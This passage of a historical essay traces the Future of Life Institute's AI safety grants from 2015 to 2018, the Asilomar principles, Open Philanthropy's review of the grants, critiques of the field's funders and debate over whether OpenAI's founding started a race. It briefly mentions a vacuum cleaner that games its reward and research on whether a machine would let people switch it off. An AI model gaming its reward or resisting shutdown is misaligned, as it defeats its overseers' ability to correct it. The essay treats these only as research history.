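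Most of this had already appeared in some form in the priorities document, including the example of a vacuum cleaner that games its reward. But only about a tenth of that document concerned learning systems, whereas nearly all of "Concrete Problems" did. "Concrete Problems" also proposed experiments that someone with an ordinary machine learning setup could run. It left out the theory of self-trusting agents and said little about superintelligence.

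The link to the 2015 grants is unusually direct, since FLI's grant appears in the paper's acknowledgements as support for Christiano, though FLI does not list the paper. His $50,000 was one of the smallest awards to a research project, but it may have influenced machine learning more than most of the others.

It is much less clear that the paper depended on the San Juan conference. Amodei and Steinhardt had argued with Yudkowsky about neural networks and testing in 2013, and Christiano had been collaborating with MIRI, so all three knew both literatures before the conference. FLI did fund one of them, and it probably made the subject more respectable to their employers and colleagues.

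### Asilomar, 2017

FLI held its second conference from 5 to 8 January 2017 at Asilomar, where Horvitz and Selman's panel had met in 2009. More than a hundred people came and drew up 23 principles, which nearly 1,800 AI and robotics researchers eventually signed. The signatories included Hassabis, Sutskever, LeCun, Bengio, Amodei, Russell and Yudkowsky.

The Asilomar principles went well beyond the 2015 letter by covering risk and superintelligence, two words the letter had avoided. Under the principles, planning should be in proportion to any catastrophic or existential risk, superintelligence should serve widely shared ethical ideals, and developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety as they compete. Two years after San Juan, prominent machine learning researchers were willing to sign a document that treated the AI risk researchers' main concern as a legitimate subject.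 The principles are also clearly linked to the 2015 conference, since FLI organised both meetings and invited many of the same people.

Signing still committed people to little. LeCun later dismissed the idea that AI might threaten humanity's existence, and the developers who endorsed cooperation were competing hard within a few years. In August 2018 the California legislature also endorsed the principles, through a concurrent resolution, which expresses legislators' opinion without requiring anyone to act. The Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) wrongly calls it a new law.

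### The second round of grants and the rest of Musk's money

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) based its next call for proposals partly on the Asilomar principles. Its *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* describes the call as the second round of the programme announced in January 2015, so in this case the connection is clear.

The 2018 round was smaller and more competitive than the 2015 round. 181 teams asked for $47 million, and ten shared $2 million. Under 6 per cent of applicants succeeded, compared with about 12 per cent in 2015. The average award rose from about $149,000 per research project to $200,000. FLI restricted the round to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. In *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018), Krakovna contrasted this focus with the diverse topics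 of 2015.

Two of the 2015 winners, Owain Evans and Stefano Ermon, won again. Evans received $225,000 to study how people might break hard problems into small pieces so that they could supervise a system more capable than themselves. Ermon, whose 2015 project had no role for learning, received $100,000 for work on inverse reinforcement learning with several agents. Dorsa Sadigh of Stanford, who received $250,000, planned to learn models of people's preferences. Only Ermon's and Sadigh's titles mention learning, and none mentions deep networks. Deep learning had taken over much of the field by then, so its absence from the titles is more surprising than in 2015. The largest awards, $276,000 each, went to Allan Dafoe for research on AI governance and to Marcus Hutter, who had supervised Legg's doctorate, for a formal study of controlling an idealised universal agent.

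Conn says both rounds came out of Musk's original $10 million pledge, which makes it possible to estimate how much was left.

| Item | Dollars |
|---|---|
| Musk's pledge | 10,000,000 |
| 2015 awards, minus the Open Philanthropy Project's $1,186,000 | 5,518,830 |
| 2018 awards | 2,000,036 |
| Remainder | 2,481,134 |

The remainder is about $2.0 million if Musk's share of the first round was the full $6 million that FLI planned to spend, or about $2.7 million if the round totalled only $6.5 million, the figure on FLI's current page. FLI's annual reports for 2015 and 2018 do not account for this money. Neither does FLI's *Finances*, which lists Musk only as the funder of the first grant programme.

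Running the competition cost too little to explain the gap, since peer review took at most 2 per cent of FLI's spending in 2015, or about $58,000. The money may have stayed in the account that paid for the grants, which the Silicon Valley Community Foundation managed as a donor-advised fund. Money in such a fund already belongs to a charity, and others recommend where it should go, which is probably why FLI lists its awards as amounts "recommended". Alternatively, Musk may never have paid the whole pledge. FLI thanked him in 2019 for "his generous donation", which fits either explanation.

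By then he had given OpenAI about $38 million, roughly five times the amount of his pledge spent on the two rounds of FLI grants.

FLI returned to Puerto Rico in January 2019 for a conference on beneficial AGI, its largest project of the previous year. Tegmark, the organiser, called it a great success a month later and expected it to lead to collaborations, but it was too early for anyone to have seen results. The meeting does show that FLI could still gather people around the subject four years on and was now willing to put general AI in the title.

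### What Open Philanthropy made of the grants

In April 2017, about a year and a half into the projects, Open Philanthropy reviewed what its $1,186,000 had achieved. It cited FLI's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops, but doubted that its money had caused much of this, because FLI would have run the competition without it.

The review is candid, but its two main judges had both been involved in the work it assessed. Howie Lempel had handled the grant, and Daniel Dewey had helped FLI run the competition before becoming Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk. FLI's staff also read the review before publication.

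Dewey thought that four of the 37 projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. He thought another nine were promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and unlikely to have happened otherwise. He had low confidence in these opinions because nobody had studied the projects in depth. About eight projects had been below the cut-off before Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Judging by their first-year reports, six of those had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Lempel thought the money had been worth spending, but was less sure about the substantial amount of time he had spent himself.

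The counts of papers and workshops are good evidence that grantees were active. Forty-three papers in eighteen months is a little over one per project, which is respectable when many projects couldn't fund even one graduate student. The counts are weaker evidence of influence. The 87 workshops include any that a grantee took part in, even if they only gave a talk at an event somebody else organised. Without the grant, a researcher might have written the same paper, or one that differed only in its introduction. A paper that opens a new line of work also counts the same as one that nobody reads.

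A comparison with the losing applicants would be more informative. Nearly 300 people applied, and some who missed out must have been almost as good as the weakest winners. If the winners published much more on safety over the next few years than these near misses, the money probably made a difference. Similar output would suggest that it funded work that would have happened anyway. Open Philanthropy's review contains no such comparison, although FLI had the applicants' names.

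Some of the best evidence of wider influence doesn't involve a grant. A programme director at the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American public funder of computer science, contacted Russell partly because of the open letter. Russell then argued for including language like FLI's in an NSF call for research on systems that monitor and assess themselves. Open Philanthropy wasn't sure that the grants had anything to do with this. It also suspected that the publicity was linked to a DARPA programme on AI that can explain its decisions, but had no specific information to confirm this.

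### Did San Juan change minds?

FLI says the meeting brought AI safety into the mainstream. The strongest evidence for this is how public positions changed. The AAAI panel of 2009 was sceptical about any loss of control. In January 2015 leading researchers signed a letter that mentioned the subject only indirectly, and in 2017 many of them signed principles that mentioned it explicitly. Soares's memory of a quick consensus in San Juan and the call from the NSF also fit FLI's view.

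One reply is that the meeting gathered people who already agreed. This is a good explanation of who did the early work, but a worse one of the grants. Legg had called AI his number one risk in 2011, Russell had raised the question in a textbook in 1994, and Musk had offered his money before he arrived. About ten of the 77 participants with biographies already had ties to both groups. But academic computer scientists led 20 of the 32 research projects, and people like Ziebart and Rubinstein had no obvious connection to MIRI or FHI. Some of them may have come to the subject mainly for the money, but they then published on it.

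The other reply is that progress in deep learning would have brought researchers in anyway. The history of adversarial examples supports this. Researchers at Google and elsewhere, including Sutskever, described these examples in 2013 after discovering them through ordinary work on image recognition. The discovery led to a very large literature that would surely have existed without FLI.

The later careers of the people who signed the letter point the same way.

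| Person | In 2015 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Signed the letter, but objected to claims of extreme danger | Changed his position in 2023, after ChatGPT; in 2025 backed a prohibition on superintelligence until it is safe |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Signed the letter | Left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger; backed the same prohibition |
| Yann LeCun | Signed the letter, but saw no reason for machines to resist people | Has continued to reject claims that AI threatens humanity's existence |
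| Ilya Sutskever | Attended and signed | Co-founded OpenAI; left in 2024 to start a company called Safe Superintelligence |
| Dario Amodei | Reviewed proposals for the grants | Led research at OpenAI; co-founded Anthropic in 2021 |
| Demis Hassabis | Helped to organise the meeting and signed | Runs Google DeepMind; in July 2026 asked for an American standards body for leading laboratories |

In May 2023 Bengio, Hinton, Sutskever, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Bengio and Hinton, who had not been in San Juan, both said that the abilities of recent language models had changed their minds, so the previous eight years of letters and conferences had apparently not persuaded them. LeCun had signed the 2015 letter and the Asilomar principles, but the same models did not change his mind.

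In surveys that Grace helped to run, the share of machine learning researchers who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49 per cent in 2016 to 69 per cent in 2022, and was 70 per cent in 2023. Almost all of the rise came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so ChatGPT can't explain it. But the rise may not be due to FLI either, because deep learning had made enormous progress by then and many other organisations were also talking about safety. Nobody asked the same question before 2015, so the surveys can't show how opinion changed in the year of the meeting.

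Progress in deep learning does not easily explain the topics researchers chose. A network that misreads a photograph is a reason to work on reliability, but not an obvious reason to ask whether a machine would let people switch it off. That question came from AI risk researchers. In 2016, when language models could barely write a coherent paragraph, Hadfield-Menell and Russell's off-switch game and Armstrong and Orseau's paper on interruptions put it in a form that machine learning researchers could use. FLI's grants helped to pay for the first and probably the second. It is plausible that the 2015 events brought some of this work forward by a few years, and that the later growth of the field would have come without them.

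### Who set the agenda

Critics have objected more to who chose this research than to its quality. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argued in the journal First Monday in 2024 that AI safety had grown out of a few overlapping communities interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. In their account, these communities sustain one another through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and their members now have influence across companies, universities and government.

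The 2015 episode supports much of this. Tallinn, Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project supplied nearly all the money. Dewey helped write the priorities document, ran the competition based on it, and then went to work for one of its funders. Steinhardt won a grant while he was advising that funder. Either side can cite the NSF's call, because a public agency took up the subject but did so on the advice of a man who advised FLI and held its largest project grant.

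The criticism has limits. Academic computer scientists received 52 per cent of the 2015 money, and the priorities document drew on comments from people like Dietterich and Kaelbling, who were outside these communities. The donors also did not displace an existing public process. These were apparently the first grants of their kind, so the realistic alternative in 2015 was probably no programme at all.

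FLI's dependence on individual donors has, if anything, increased. Its largest donor by far is the programmer Vitalik Buterin, who made an unconditional gift in 2021. In 2024 FLI spent $17 million, about half of it on grants to other organisations. It raised only $85,000 from individual and new donors and drew the rest from its endowment. FLI says Buterin has no role in its decisions, and because his gift was unconditional, FLI does not have to please anyone. It also would not have to change course if other donors lost confidence in it.

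A related complaint is that all this drew attention to distant dangers and away from harm that AI was already doing. The computer scientist Margaret Mitchell made this complaint in 2023, when FLI published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The letter cited her research, but she thought the letter relied on questionable assumptions and neglected people AI was already hurting.

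The 2015 grants were more mixed than this complaint suggests. Five awards, worth $599,210 or 9 per cent of the money, funded work on jobs, legal liability, weapons and financial trading. The five reliability projects, worth another 12 per cent, also applied to systems in use. But none of the 37 titles mentions bias or discrimination, which soon became the best-known present harms of machine learning. The complaint fits the 2018 round better, because FLI limited that round to general AI. It is harder to say whether the grants took attention from other research. Musk gave his money because he feared very capable machines, and he seems unlikely to have otherwise spent it on studying discrimination in lending or hiring.

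### Did the contacts help to start a race?

The most serious charge comes from AI risk researchers. Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that OpenAI's launch had wrecked a "nascent spirit of cooperation" and done enormous harm. Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, as quoted in *Book review*, describes similar feelings at DeepMind. Hassabis had hoped that the best developers would build powerful AI in one joint project, and people who shared that hope saw OpenAI's founding as "the Fall".

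Hassabis also had a personal grievance. Page had agreed to set up a safety council with Musk as a member, and it met once, at SpaceX, with Hassabis and the investor Reid Hoffman also there. According to R&D World, Musk decided that the council was "basically bullshit". Hassabis was angry because he believed that Musk and Hoffman had accepted an invitation made in good faith, listened to DeepMind's plans, and then used what they heard to help set up a competitor, which became a second leading laboratory.

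A small example shows why a second laboratory matters. Suppose two laboratories are evenly matched, and each values winning without causing a disaster at 100 and any other outcome at 0. The winner has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster if it was careful and a 20 per cent chance if it rushed. If both are careful or both rush, each is equally likely to win. If only one rushes, it has a 90 per cent chance of winning.

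| | Other laboratory is careful | Other laboratory rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 0.5 × 0.95 × 100 = 47.5 | 0.1 × 0.95 × 100 = 9.5 |
| Rush | 0.9 × 0.80 × 100 = 72 | 0.5 × 0.80 × 100 = 40 |

Each laboratory does better by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush and get 40. If both were careful, each would get 47.5. A laboratory without a competitor would have no such reason to rush. FLI funded research on this problem in 2018, granting The Anh Han of Teesside University $224,747 to study what would make competitors keep to a safety agreement.

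Russell testified about the same pressure at the 2026 trial. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said that people at Google DeepMind had said they feared being in a race they couldn't pull out of. The Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reports that he also told the court the "winner-take-all" struggle over AI was itself a threat to humanity. Musk's lawyers were paying him $5,000 an hour, but he had been making similar arguments for years without a fee.

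People on LessWrong debated in *How to think about and deal with OpenAI* whether OpenAI was to blame. One participant argued that it had left the world with two leading laboratories to coordinate instead of one, and had drawn in new competitors and investors by publishing its methods. Others doubted that cooperation would have lasted anyway, because AI promised too large an advantage and cost too little to develop for one group to keep it to itself. Another reply was that OpenAI had employed Christiano and other safety researchers for years, to which a critic answered that they could have got jobs at DeepMind.

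The doubters seem right that some competitor would have appeared. Google's purchase of DeepMind had already shown what such a company might be worth, and Facebook and Baidu had large laboratories. But the timing and the people could have been different, and Musk now accepts some responsibility. In an interview published by CEO Interviews in 2026, he said that creating OpenAI, and the later departure of the people who founded Anthropic, had unintended "knock-on effects that accelerated AI". By then he had started his own laboratory, xAI.

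Very little of this leads back to the San Juan meeting. The longer history of contact is more open to the charge. Yudkowsky had helped connect DeepMind to Thiel, Tallinn had invested in it, and Bostrom's book had alarmed Musk. All three were trying to warn people or stay close to the work, but each helped bring money into the field or persuade a rich man that he had to act. Musk was worried about other people's laboratories when he told Tegmark in December 2014 that a safety programme might let reckless researchers forge ahead.

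Hassabis and Musk both now want the competitors to restrain one another. Hassabis has proposed a standards body within the American government, modelled on the organisation that oversees stockbrokers. Musk would rather start with the companies. Fortune's *Elon Musk says rival AI labs should peer review frontier models* (2026) reports that in July 2026 he suggested they hold a safety call every few weeks and review each other's most advanced models before release, with the government as a last resort.
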